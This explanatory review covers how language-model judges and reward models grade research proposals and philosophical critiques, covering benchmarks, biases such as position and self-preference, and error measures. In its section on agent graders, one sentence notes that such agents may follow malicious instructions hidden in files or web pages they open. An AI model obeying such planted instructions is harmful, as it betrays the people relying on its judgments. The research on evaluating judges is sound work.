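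This arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. A language model that compares the same two texts twice will usually make the same mistake twice, so repeating a comparison adds much less information than the formula implies. The statistical model also assumes that quality lies on a single scale. If the judge consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths can reproduce its verdicts. A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the proposals are good, because the best of 100 poor proposals still comes first. Adding a few proposals of known quality to the comparisons would help.

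### Searching the literature first

A judge that can look up earlier work is more likely to detect that an idea is old. InnoEval, the system from Qiao and colleagues, first divides a proposal into parts such as its motivation, research question and method. For each part, an agent searches the web, code repositories and databases of papers. It keeps the most relevant results, reads them in full, rewrites the queries that worked badly and searches again. Another agent then picks out passages that support or contradict the proposal.

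Five simulated reviewers with different academic backgrounds score the proposal from 0 to 10 for clarity, novelty, feasibility, validity and significance. The system hides part of the evidence from each reviewer to imitate the gaps in a real person's knowledge. It then combines the reviews into a report with an overall score, a decision and suggested improvements. For example, if the search found an earlier paper about voting across languages, the five-language proposal might lose points for novelty but gain some for feasibility.

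InnoEval evaluates ideas using only material from before a chosen date. The cutoff is essential for testing because Qiao and colleagues took their test ideas from conference papers, which an unrestricted search could find. In these tests, InnoEval identified the better of two ideas in 81% of easy pairs and 63% of hard ones.

*ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a review of a research proposal instead of giving it a score. To judge soundness, the system lists the proposal's methods, finds papers that used similar ones and summarises how well those methods worked. To judge contribution, it lists the ways the proposal might be new and compares each with the abstracts of related papers, one paper at a time.

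Moussa and colleagues tested ScholarEval on 117 ideas from four sciences, using 1,076 points that human reviewers had made about them. A language model scored how well each automated review covered those points, from 1 to 5. ScholarEval running on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 2.77, compared with 2.18 for the model alone. The search helped, but the reviews still missed much of what the human reviewers had noticed. It also eliminated invalid references, which made up at least 14% of those Claude gave on its own.

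An evaluation takes about 12 minutes and costs up to $3. The system's main weakness is judging unusual ideas. Moussa and colleagues acknowledge that it may misjudge a method nobody has yet shown to work, because the system looks for evidence in published results. They argue that such cases are uncommon because most ideas have some precedent, but a research group may be most interested in the exceptions.

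### Running code and checking claims

Unlike the graders described so far, which evaluate the proposal from text, an agent grader can also produce new evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the grader chooses a check, runs it, records the result and uses it to decide what to do next. For the five-language proposal, the grader might confirm that the test questions are available, run the method on 50 of them and compare the results with those from asking the same questions five times in English.

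A pilot experiment comes closest to supplying what a proposal's reviewer lacks, a result. But a small pilot may not reveal much. With 50 questions, an improvement from 60% to 66% could easily be due to chance. In most laboratory sciences, even a quick test like this isn't possible.

Agent graders have done well when they have something definite to inspect. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a grader that examined financial spreadsheets agreed with experts on 96.4% of 1,152 decisions, although these came from only 12 spreadsheets. A study by You and colleagues found that agent graders had no consistent advantage over graders that reason without tools on three standard tests in which a grader chooses the better of two answers. The best agent grader scored 83.7 on one test, against 73.9 for the best grader without tools, but 66.7 against 67.7 on another. These tests use fixed texts and only partly measure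 the ability to find evidence.

The extra steps create new ways to fail. According to You and colleagues, an agent may check the wrong claim or misread a tool's output, and its verdict may then look well supported when it isn't. An agent that opens files and web pages may also follow malicious instructions hidden in them.

### Training a reward model

The sixth design learns from expert preferences. A developer collects pairs of proposals on the same topic and asks experts which is better. The developer then takes a language model, replaces its text output with a single number r and trains it to give the preferred proposal the higher number. The usual loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

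L = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where x is the topic, y₁ is the proposal that the expert preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the model's scores in place of the strengths. If the model gives the preferred proposal 1.2 and the other 0.4, it assigns a probability of 69% to the expert's choice, and the loss is 0.37. If it gives the scores the other way round, the probability is 31% and the loss is 1.17. Training changes the model more in the second case.

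Once trained, the model can score a new proposal without an expert or a rubric. Only differences between its scores are meaningful, because adding the same number to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. The model also gives no reasons for a score unless the developer trains it to write them first.

Building an automated grader mainly requires expert time. At the 32 minutes per proposal that reviewers needed in the study by Si and colleagues, judging 1,000 pairs with no proposals in common would take 1,067 hours. Experts can instead rate items individually, as they did for the judge trained on philosophical critiques, and a developer can form several pairs from the same ratings. The model will still learn any bias that the experts share, and its scores may be unreliable for proposals unlike those in its training data.

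A grader with specialised training doesn't always beat a better general model. Dev and colleagues also tested Prometheus, a family of models trained for grading. Its error was 28.6% on the essays and 34.6% on the harmful requests, compared with 13.4% and 9.8% for GPT-4.1. Dev and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the older, weaker models Prometheus was built on.

### Biases and their remedies

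When an LLM judge compares two texts, their order can affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues gave judges each pair in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would choose the first text half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of this, but Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't expose the bias, because a judge that always chose the first text would give the same verdict every time. The usual remedy is to run both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of judge calls.

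Evidence on whether automated judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this more directly by pairing answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long but no more informative. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one 12 points more often. Developers can correct for length statistically or give the judge a specific rubric. Lin found no preference for longer answers among judges given such a rubric.

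Formatting had a larger effect in Soumik's tests. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. Removing the formatting before grading is a simple solution.

Judges may also favour text written by language models, especially their own. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges of images and text tended to give their own outputs higher scores. Using a judge from a different company prevents a model from grading its own output, but many models may share a preference for model-written text, which may be why models ranked Co-Scientist's output higher than human experts did. Rewriting every proposal in the same style, as Si and colleagues did for their human reviewers, removes some of the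 clues about who wrote it. Lin found no sign that judges with a rubric favoured their own model family.

Many judges also avoid the ends of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores on 1,548 items from student essays. When the human score rose by one point, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. Random error in the human scores explains part of this, but not all. Bunched scores do little harm to a ranking if they stay in the same order, but they can make a fixed cut-off useless. If nearly every proposal scores 6 or 7, a rule that accepts only those above 8 will reject even the best ones.

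Examples with known scores can help the judge use the whole scale. *MADRAG* (2026) studied essays that human raters had given the highest or lowest mark. A single judge's scores were off by more than 1.5 points on average. Combining several judges with retrieved examples reduced the error to about one point, and most of the improvement came from the examples. Dividing the work among several judges without examples helped little and sometimes made the scores less accurate.

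Developers can also combine remedies. Soumik asked model judges to score five criteria and reason step by step, and ran each comparison in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5 points, reaching 71%, at about a tenth of a cent per evaluation.

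## How well graders judge research ideas

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from essays, exam answers and chatbot replies. Testing graders on research ideas is harder because nobody knows at the time which ideas are good. Researchers have checked graders' judgments against those of experts who read the same ideas, against those of peer reviewers who read the finished papers, and against the papers that other people published later. All three standards are imperfect, so some of a grader's apparent mistakes are errors in the standard.

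### Experts' opinions

The largest test, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), asked scientists about possible extensions of their own work. It started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), mostly in biology and medicine. A language model extracted the scientific puzzle and its background from each preprint, and 26 models proposed hypotheses without seeing the authors' own hypotheses. Each author received five hypotheses about their paper and rated how novel and feasible each one was, how likely it was to be true and how willing they would be to pursue it. Discarding careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

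They then gave the same instructions to three LLM judges from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The scientists marked weak ideas harshly, while the judges rated nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to give extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on a nine-point scale.

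The bunched scores also made comparisons between hypotheses unreliable. Bao and colleagues held out 5,000 pairs in which a scientist had rated one hypothesis above another. Judges that scored each hypothesis separately did no better than chance at picking the scientist's choice, partly because they often gave both the same score. Judges asked to compare the two directly matched the scientist 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question without changing its meaning shifted their preferences. Simpler measures of novelty, such as counting unusual word sequences, were also close to chance.

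Bao and colleagues got better results by training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, as a reward model on the scientists' preferences. In biology, it picked the hypothesis the scientist preferred 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best of three leading ready-made reward models scored between 49% and 55%. The scientists' preferences were therefore regular enough for a small model to learn, even though much larger models prompted as judges failed to predict them. The training has to cover each quality, because models trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis 41% to 49% of the time.

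Bao and colleagues say that their reward model exceeds the agreement between human reviewers, which they put at 61%. That figure is the rate at which two reviewers at the same conference preferred the same one of two submitted papers, averaged over 46 conferences. Because the preprint authors were different people doing a different task, the figure doesn't show how consistent they were, so it can't show whether the reward model predicts an author's preferences better than a colleague would.

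The authors' ratings also had biases that a reward model could learn. Authors were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or likely to be true. All participants knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and the study can't separate their reaction to that from their opinion of the ideas.

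*Ideation Arena* avoided this problem by hiding the source of each proposal. Fourteen models and ten versions of research agents each wrote a proposal for new research from the titles and abstracts of the works cited in a published computer science paper. Then 105 computer scientists compared over 6,000 pairs of proposals, each pair on the same topic.

When 14 models judged the same pairs, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview agreed with the researchers most often, at 72.56% for overall quality. The others ranged from 59.5% to 68.8%, and random guessing would have scored 50.6%. Feasibility was the hardest quality to judge, and only three models agreed with the researchers on it more than 60% of the time. Being good at writing proposals didn't make a model good at judging them. GPT-5.1 wrote the proposals the researchers liked best but ranked ninth as a judge.

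Whether 72.56% is a good score depends on how often two researchers agree, and the published figures on this are hard to reconcile. *Ideation Arena* reports 56.8% agreement and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for the comparisons that at least two researchers judged. Because verdicts were split about evenly between the first and second proposal, 56.8% agreement corresponds to an alpha of about 0.15, and an alpha of 0.61 to about 77% agreement.

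The two figures for agreement between researchers, 56.8% and 77%, lead to opposite conclusions about the judge. Suppose each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 56.8% when p is about 68%. A perfect grader would then agree with a researcher only 68% of the time, less often than Gemini 3 Pro Preview did. That is possible if the judge makes the same errors as the researchers, but it would be surprising. If the researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time, the judge agreed with them slightly less often than a second researcher would.

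Position bias could also have affected the winning score. The study reran 11 judges on 500 comparisons with the proposals in the opposite order, but couldn't include Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which was no longer available. Ten judges gave the same verdict in both orders 71% to 93% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 45% of the time. The best of the 11, Kimi K2, agreed with the researchers 70.3% of the time averaged over both orders, so a score slightly above 70% doesn't seem to depend on a favorable order. Proposal length explains little of the disagreement between judges and researchers. Between systems of similar strength, the judges chose the longer proposal 59% of the time and the researchers 56%.

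The most favourable result for a prompted judge comes from a much smaller test with a newer model. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) describes a database of findings and open problems from 256,227 AI papers, which agents can search when they develop ideas. LLM judges evaluated the ideas, and three experts scored 72 of them as a check on the judges. Scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores across six qualities, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. Four weaker judges had lower correlations with the experts, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

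There are several reasons to be cautious about the result. The sample was small, so the correlation for any one quality is imprecise. GPT-6 Astra had also written all the ideas, through six systems that ran on it. Liu and colleagues removed the systems' names but kept each system's format, so the judge and the experts may have agreed partly because they liked the same kind of presentation.

If 0.59 is the judge's correlation with the average score of all three experts, it falls short of the 0.67 expected of a fourth expert. If it is the average of the judge's correlations with each expert separately, the judge did about as well as another expert would.

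GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with one another on every quality except soundness, which is whether the argument for an idea holds together. On soundness it did worse, even though the experts also agreed least on that quality.

### Peer reviewers' scores

Soundness matters most when a grader has to stop bad experiments before anyone pays for them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models judge the soundness of proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to the AI conference ICLR. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. Ho and colleagues called a proposal sound if the reviewers' average soundness score for the paper was 3 or more, and unsound if it was 2 or less. They dropped papers that scored in between or on which the reviewers disagreed too much, leaving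 641 sound and 458 unsound proposals.

With an ordinary prompt, the models accepted on average 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. The second figure varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of the unsound proposals, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 72% and GPT-5.4 accepted 35%. GPT-5.4 also accepted only 75% of the sound proposals.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. The average false-positive rate dropped to 19.9%, but the models accepted only 36.2% of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal in the set. The difference between the acceptance rates for sound and unsound proposals was 18 percentage points with the first prompt and 16 with the strict one, so the strict prompt made the models reject more proposals without making them better at telling sound from unsound. The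 exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which accepted 66% of the sound proposals and 28% of the unsound ones with the strict prompt, a much better balance than before.

These figures may be unfair to the models because the reviewers had seen the experimental results. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models' average false-positive rate against these verdicts was 64.8%.

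The same exercise gives a rough comparison between people and models, although Ho and colleagues do not present it as a human benchmark. The published percentages imply that the researchers accepted 69 of the 119 proposals that the reviewers had considered sound (58%) and 17 of the 208 that they had considered unsound (8%), a difference of 50 points. The largest difference for any model on the same proposals was 38 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted 83% of the sound proposals and 46% of the unsound ones. The researchers were therefore better at predicting the reviewers' verdicts, but they rejected many proposals that the reviewers considered sound. They may have recognised some of the papers, all of which were public.

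The models could detect obvious mistakes. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's acceptance rate dropped from 77% to 1%. Real submissions usually have less obvious weaknesses, such as an unsuitable baseline. ScholarEval, a system from Moussa and colleagues that searches the literature, still approved 66% of the unsound proposals when Ho and colleagues required a score of 8 for approval.

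In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) found that the models they tested had even more trouble judging novelty. They built RINoBench, a set of 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions in 2022 and 2023, and combined the reviewers' novelty ratings for each idea into one score from 1 to 5. They kept only papers whose reviewers had largely agreed. Each model received a summary of the idea and, on average, 25 titles and abstracts of related work, so it didn't have to find the earlier research itself.

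GPT-5 was the best of seven models, but its macro F1 (the average of the F1s for each of the five scores) was 17.2 out of 100 on the 277 test ideas, below the 18.5 or so expected from choosing scores at random. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would have been off by 0.86. None of the models identified any of the 15 ideas that the reviewers had considered entirely unoriginal.

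This shows that the models' novelty scores can't replace the reviewers' scores, but it is weak evidence about whether the models can rank ideas. Macro F1 gives no credit for a score that is close to the reviewers' score, and it gives the 15 least original ideas as much weight as the 87 in the middle category. A judge that put all the ideas in the right order but used only 3s and 4s would get a low macro F1. A research group would need a good ranking to choose its best ten ideas, but Schopf and Färber report no measure of ranking.

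The judges' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5 covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. Its explanations were longer than the reviewers', so it had more chances to mention the right points, and another language model decided which points matched. Even so, GPT-5 seems to have identified most of what mattered to the reviewers but given it different weight, so anyone who checked only its explanations would probably have trusted its scores too much.

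### What other researchers did later

*HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) evaluates research ideas by comparing them with later papers instead of asking for anyone's opinion. Jiang had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 ideas on ten AI topics. The model looked up papers published before June 2023 for half of the ideas and received only the topic name for the rest. Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 AI papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, using software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

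An idea that resembled no later paper closely enough scored zero. Otherwise it received the score of its most successful match:

score = 0.6 × citations + 0.4 × venue

Citations are scaled from 0 to 1, and venue is 1 if the paper appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. Of the ideas based on a literature search, 81% matched a later paper, compared with 42% of the others. The two groups' average scores were 0.297 and 0.119. Qwen3-32B, the only judge, rated their overall quality almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10.

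In the group based on a literature search, ideas that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that sound novel. But the scoring method partly guarantees this result, because an unusual idea resembles fewer papers than a conventional one and is therefore less likely to score above zero, whatever its quality. Jiang acknowledges that the method favours conformity. In the other group, the correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

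The score is also a crude measure of impact. The median for ideas based on a search was 0.403, almost exactly the score an idea gets for resembling a leading conference paper with hardly any citations. Some of the later papers may also have been in the model's training data, which ran until December 2023, six months into the period being predicted. This affects both groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. The result therefore supports a more modest claim, that one judge's overall scores didn't distinguish ideas that resembled later research from those that didn't.

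Comparing proposals with later papers still requires a judge to decide what counts as a match. Liu and colleagues gave several systems only the literature available before each of 69 papers and let them submit up to ten proposals per paper. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether any proposal had taken the same direction as the paper. For IdeaScientist, Astra counted 67% of the papers as matched and Opus only 40%. For the multi-agent version of InsightPro, the figures were 79% and 68%. Both graders gave InsightPro the higher match rate, but they differed on how often either system had anticipated real research.

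### Wording and authorship

Judges may overrate ideas written by language models because those ideas are presented more persuasively. Bao and colleagues had two of their judges rate the novelty of the scientists' original hypotheses and the models' alternatives. DeepSeek R1 gave the scientists' hypotheses an average of 6.20 and the models' 7.30. The averages from Gemini 2.5 Flash were 4.36 and 6.67.

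It isn't clear whether all of this gap is a mistake, because the scientists hadn't scored their own hypotheses for comparison. The experts in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues also rated AI ideas as more novel, by 0.8 points. The judges' gaps were larger, at 1.1 and 2.3 points, but the scales, fields and ideas were different.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested the effect of presentation directly. They had a language model write 15 versions of the idea in each of 600 papers. Some versions kept the content but were wordier, grander or more confident. Others removed the supporting detail, introduced a logical flaw or added substance. Human annotators checked a sample of the rewrites meant to change only the style and found that about 93% kept the scientific content.

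Four general-purpose models scored the stronger of two versions of an idea higher only 50% of the time on average. When the good idea was worded plainly and the weakened one impressively, they scored the good idea higher 55% of the time. Because a tie counted as a failure, these results are better than a comparison with random guessing suggests. The judges also varied widely. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, recognised the stronger version 70% to 86% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 2% to 30% of the time.

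Changes in wording also affected which ideas would have been selected. When Ji and colleagues rewrote the ideas in another style and ranked all 600 again, an average of 4.6% of the top five and 15.9% of the top thirty changed. A research group testing the top thirty ideas would therefore replace about five of them because of style. Rewriting affected clarity scores most, which is reasonable because wording can make an idea clearer, but it also changed feasibility scores, which should depend on the content.

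Telling the judges to watch out for style hardly helped. Ji and colleagues had more success with a separate model trained to identify a text's style and warn the judge about it. With its help, the judges preferred the stronger version 76% of the time and resisted impressive wording 90% of the time. The training and test used the same kinds of style, so the method may work less well on other styles.

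This experiment shows that wording can mislead a judge, but wording may not be why the judges in the study by Bao and colleagues preferred the models' hypotheses, since those hypotheses differed in content as well as style. Liu and colleagues also cite RQ-Bench, a test of research questions in which models' preferences sometimes differed from experts'.

### Why the results conflict

| Test | Yardstick | Items | Best result for a grader | Main weakness |
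|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues, prompted judges | Preprint authors | 25,139 sets of ratings | Correlation of at most 0.35 | Authors knew that AI wrote the hypotheses |
| Bao and colleagues, reward model | Preprint authors | 5,000 pairs | 62–69% of pairs in biology | Human agreement figure comes from another task |
| *Ideation Arena* | 105 computer scientists | Over 6,000 pairs | 72.6% of pairs (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) | Conflicting figures for expert agreement |
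| Liu and colleagues | Three experts | 72 ideas | Correlation of 0.59 (GPT-6 Astra) | The best judge wrote all the ideas |
| Ho and colleagues | Conference reviewers | 1,099 proposals | 75% of sound and 35% of unsound proposals accepted (GPT-5.4) | Reviewers had seen the results |
| Schopf and Färber | Conference reviewers | 277 test ideas | Macro F1 of 17.2 (GPT-5) | No measure of ranking |
| Jiang | Later papers | 200 ideas | No significant correlation with overall score (Qwen3-32B) | Rewards resemblance to published work |
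| Ji and colleagues | Deliberately altered ideas | 600 ideas | Stronger version scored higher 70–86% of the time without help (Qwen3.5-4B) | Ties count as errors |

Some of the conflict comes from using different measures. If a grader's scores and an expert's scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For GPT-6 Astra's correlation of 0.59, this gives 70%, close to the 72.6% that Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached in *Ideation Arena*. Yet Liu and colleagues say that their result "supports using it as a judge", while *Ideation Arena* concludes that models "cannot reliably reproduce" expert preferences. The two studies disagree mainly about what standard a judge should meet, since Liu and colleagues measure the model against another expert and *Ideation Arena* measures it against complete agreement.

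The same formula converts the correlation of 0.35 in the study by Bao and colleagues to 61%, still clearly lower. The age of the judge models may explain part of the difference. On Liu and colleagues' 72 ideas, the weakest and strongest judges had correlations of 0.43 and 0.59, which correspond to 64% and 70% of pairs, so a better model helps, but only moderately. The judges in the Bao study also assessed different material. They were given hypotheses in biology and medicine, while the other two studies used longer proposals in computer science, for which language models probably have more relevant training data.

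The expert ratings used to test the graders may also have been noisy. Two reviewers who agree on 61% of pairs have ratings that correlate at about 0.34. If the preprint authors' ratings were this noisy, a grader with a correlation of 0.35 would agree with an author about as well as another expert would, and even a perfect grader would reach only 0.58. Bao and colleagues' result would then look much less like a failure. Checking this would require a second set of ratings for the same hypotheses.

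Sample size can't explain the differences between the larger studies. More than 6,000 comparisons are enough to estimate a judge's accuracy to within about one percentage point, if the comparisons are independent. But Liu and colleagues used only 72 ideas, so chance alone could have made GPT-6 Astra look better or worse than a human expert.

The clearest remaining weakness of newer judges is assessing whether an idea would work. Feasibility was the hardest quality to judge in *Ideation Arena*, and GPT-6 Astra's results were good except on soundness. Ho and colleagues also tested soundness, but the strongest models in their test predate GPT-6 Astra, so the 74% false-positive rate shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the newest judges. GPT-5.4's rate was already less than half of that, although Claude Opus 4.6's was hardly better than the average.

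Newer judges are still sensitive to how much detail an idea contains. Liu and colleagues expanded short descriptions of ideas into longer research plans without changing the central idea. For the ideas from their multi-agent system, the average soundness score from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while importance scores fell slightly. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a longer plan can fill real gaps in an argument, and the systems could look up more evidence while writing it. But a grader may score a long proposal above a short one simply because someone spent more time on it.

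GPT-6 Astra may favour its own writing. It gave the proposals it wrote with the multi-agent system an average quality score of 82.1 out of 100, while Opus 5.5 gave them 76.7. The two judges' averages were within two points of each other on proposals that four other models wrote with the same system. Opus may instead have been unusually strict with Astra's proposals, and Liu and colleagues did not have experts rate the other models' proposals to settle the question.

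On average, Astra also rated the importance of these proposals 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale than Opus did, whichever model had written them. A research group that used a fixed cut-off would therefore have to reset it each time it changed judges.

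## Grading critiques where no answer is known

Researchers can eventually test a research idea by carrying it out. But no experiment will show whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory, and philosophers have settled very few of their large disputes, so nobody can check a grader of philosophical work against the right answers. Cooper and colleagues instead check graders against expert ratings of individual arguments, and leave open whether the conclusions are correct.

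### Rating an argument in its context

Cooper and colleagues have experts rate critiques. A critique is a text that tries to refute another text, which they call the position. The position can be a single statement or a long essay, and it supplies the context needed to judge the critique.

The objection about infinite amounts of well-being, for example, is hard to dispute but isn't central to utilitarianism. Objections based on cases like the trolley problem, where most people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than an action's consequences, challenge the core of the theory but rely on intuitions that a utilitarian may not share. A simple version of the trolley objection adds little if the position being critiqued already addresses it.

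Since an objection can be good in one respect and bad in another, the experts give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would collapse if the claims that the critique attacks were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it means |
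| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The rubric defines centrality numerically. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. Z is then 75% likely. Refuting X completely would cut that by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.17, the proportion by which the critique weakens the whole position. The rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and mistakes to get the overall score.

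Experts agree more about the overall score than about centrality or strength. One position in the collection is that approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, is good because it lets them vote honestly without thinking about strategy. A critique of this position is that a voter who likes A and B almost equally still has to consider whether voting for B might make A lose. Four experts rated this critique as follows.

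| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden or Gloor | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength scores range from 0.55 to 0.94, but the overall scores differ by only 0.08. A rater can describe this critique as a strong attack on a minor claim or a weaker attack on a major one, and both descriptions give similar overall scores. Cooper and colleagues therefore don't try to resolve disagreements about either score separately.

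Other rules in the rubric stop critiques from earning easy credit. A critique gets no credit for strength by pointing out that most philosophers reject a position, or by complaining in general terms that the position fails to justify its claims. A point that the position's author obviously already knew counts for little. When a position is ambiguous, raters give extra weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

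### The LMCA dataset

The collection is called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). The 2025 paper describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. By August 2026, according to Cooper and colleagues, the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Its subjects include ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. In the 2025 version, 168 positions came from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Others came from philosophy coursework, language models and collections of competitive debates.

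Language models wrote about half of the 951 critiques. To find critiques that were hard to grade, the group generated a large number, had its best LLM judges score them and picked those on which the judges disagreed. It also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not they were good. This selection makes LMCA a demanding test, but judges probably make more mistakes on it than they would on ordinary critiques.

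### A mistaken critique that a model rated highly

One LMCA position is meant to refute the common view that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. Its two premises, about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's novels, are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. According to the position, both premises merely describe facts.

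One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations. Another critique is that the real problem is in the second premise. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including the moral ones, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

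Three experts rated both critiques, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken one.

| Score | Mistaken critique: experts | Mistaken critique: Opus 4 | Correct critique: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95–1.00 |

Opus 4's high centrality score was correct, since the position would collapse if its first premise did contain a moral claim. The model wrote that the premise "describes a belief", but still treated the "ought" inside that belief as a moral claim. This error led to the other high scores.

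This was one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. They found that adding example ratings to the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures.

The case also shows that experts can agree on how good a critique is even when the underlying question is unsettled, which makes the approach attractive. Philosophers still argue about whether moral claims can follow from factual ones, but the three experts gave almost identical scores to both critiques.

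### The weighted pairwise ranking error

To measure how well a judge does on LMCA, Cooper and colleagues use the weighted error introduced earlier, in which each pair in the wrong order costs the gap between the expert's two overall scores. They compare only critiques of the same position. For a position with n pairs, the error is

(1/n) × Σ gap × m

where m is 0 for the right order, ½ for a tie and 1 for the wrong order.

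Suppose an expert gives three critiques scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and a judge gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Pair | Expert's gap | Judge's verdict | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.3 | Wrong order | 0.30 |
| First and third | 0.8 | Tie | 0.40 |
| Second and third | 0.5 | Right order | 0.00 |

The losses add up to 0.70, so the error is 0.70/3, or 0.23. Random guessing would lose half of every gap on average, for an error of 0.27. The judge is only slightly better than chance, mainly because it failed to separate the best critique from the worst. If it had ranked the worst critique last and swapped the top two, its error would have been 0.10. The error for a whole dataset is the average of the errors at each position.

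Unlike measures based on the distance between scores, this measure is unaffected by how generous or strict a judge is. Distance-based measures can also reward a judge for caution. In the 2025 data, the average overall rating was a little above 0.3. A judge that gave every critique this average could not tell a good critique from a bad one, yet it had a lower mean squared error than all but a few leading models.

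On 856 pairs from the 2025 data, GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, compared with 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random scoring. Random guessing loses half of each gap on average, so the average gap must have been about 0.35, and GPT-5 lost 23% of it. This means GPT-5 ordered about 77% of the pairs correctly when each pair is weighted by its gap. This weighted figure tends to be higher than ordinary pairwise accuracy because pairs with large gaps are usually easier.

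Extra reasoning time made little difference to the 2025 models. Claude Opus 4's error fell from 0.099 to 0.094 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it carries over poorly to philosophy. Reasoning may help newer models more. In a small test, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning and 0.065 without.

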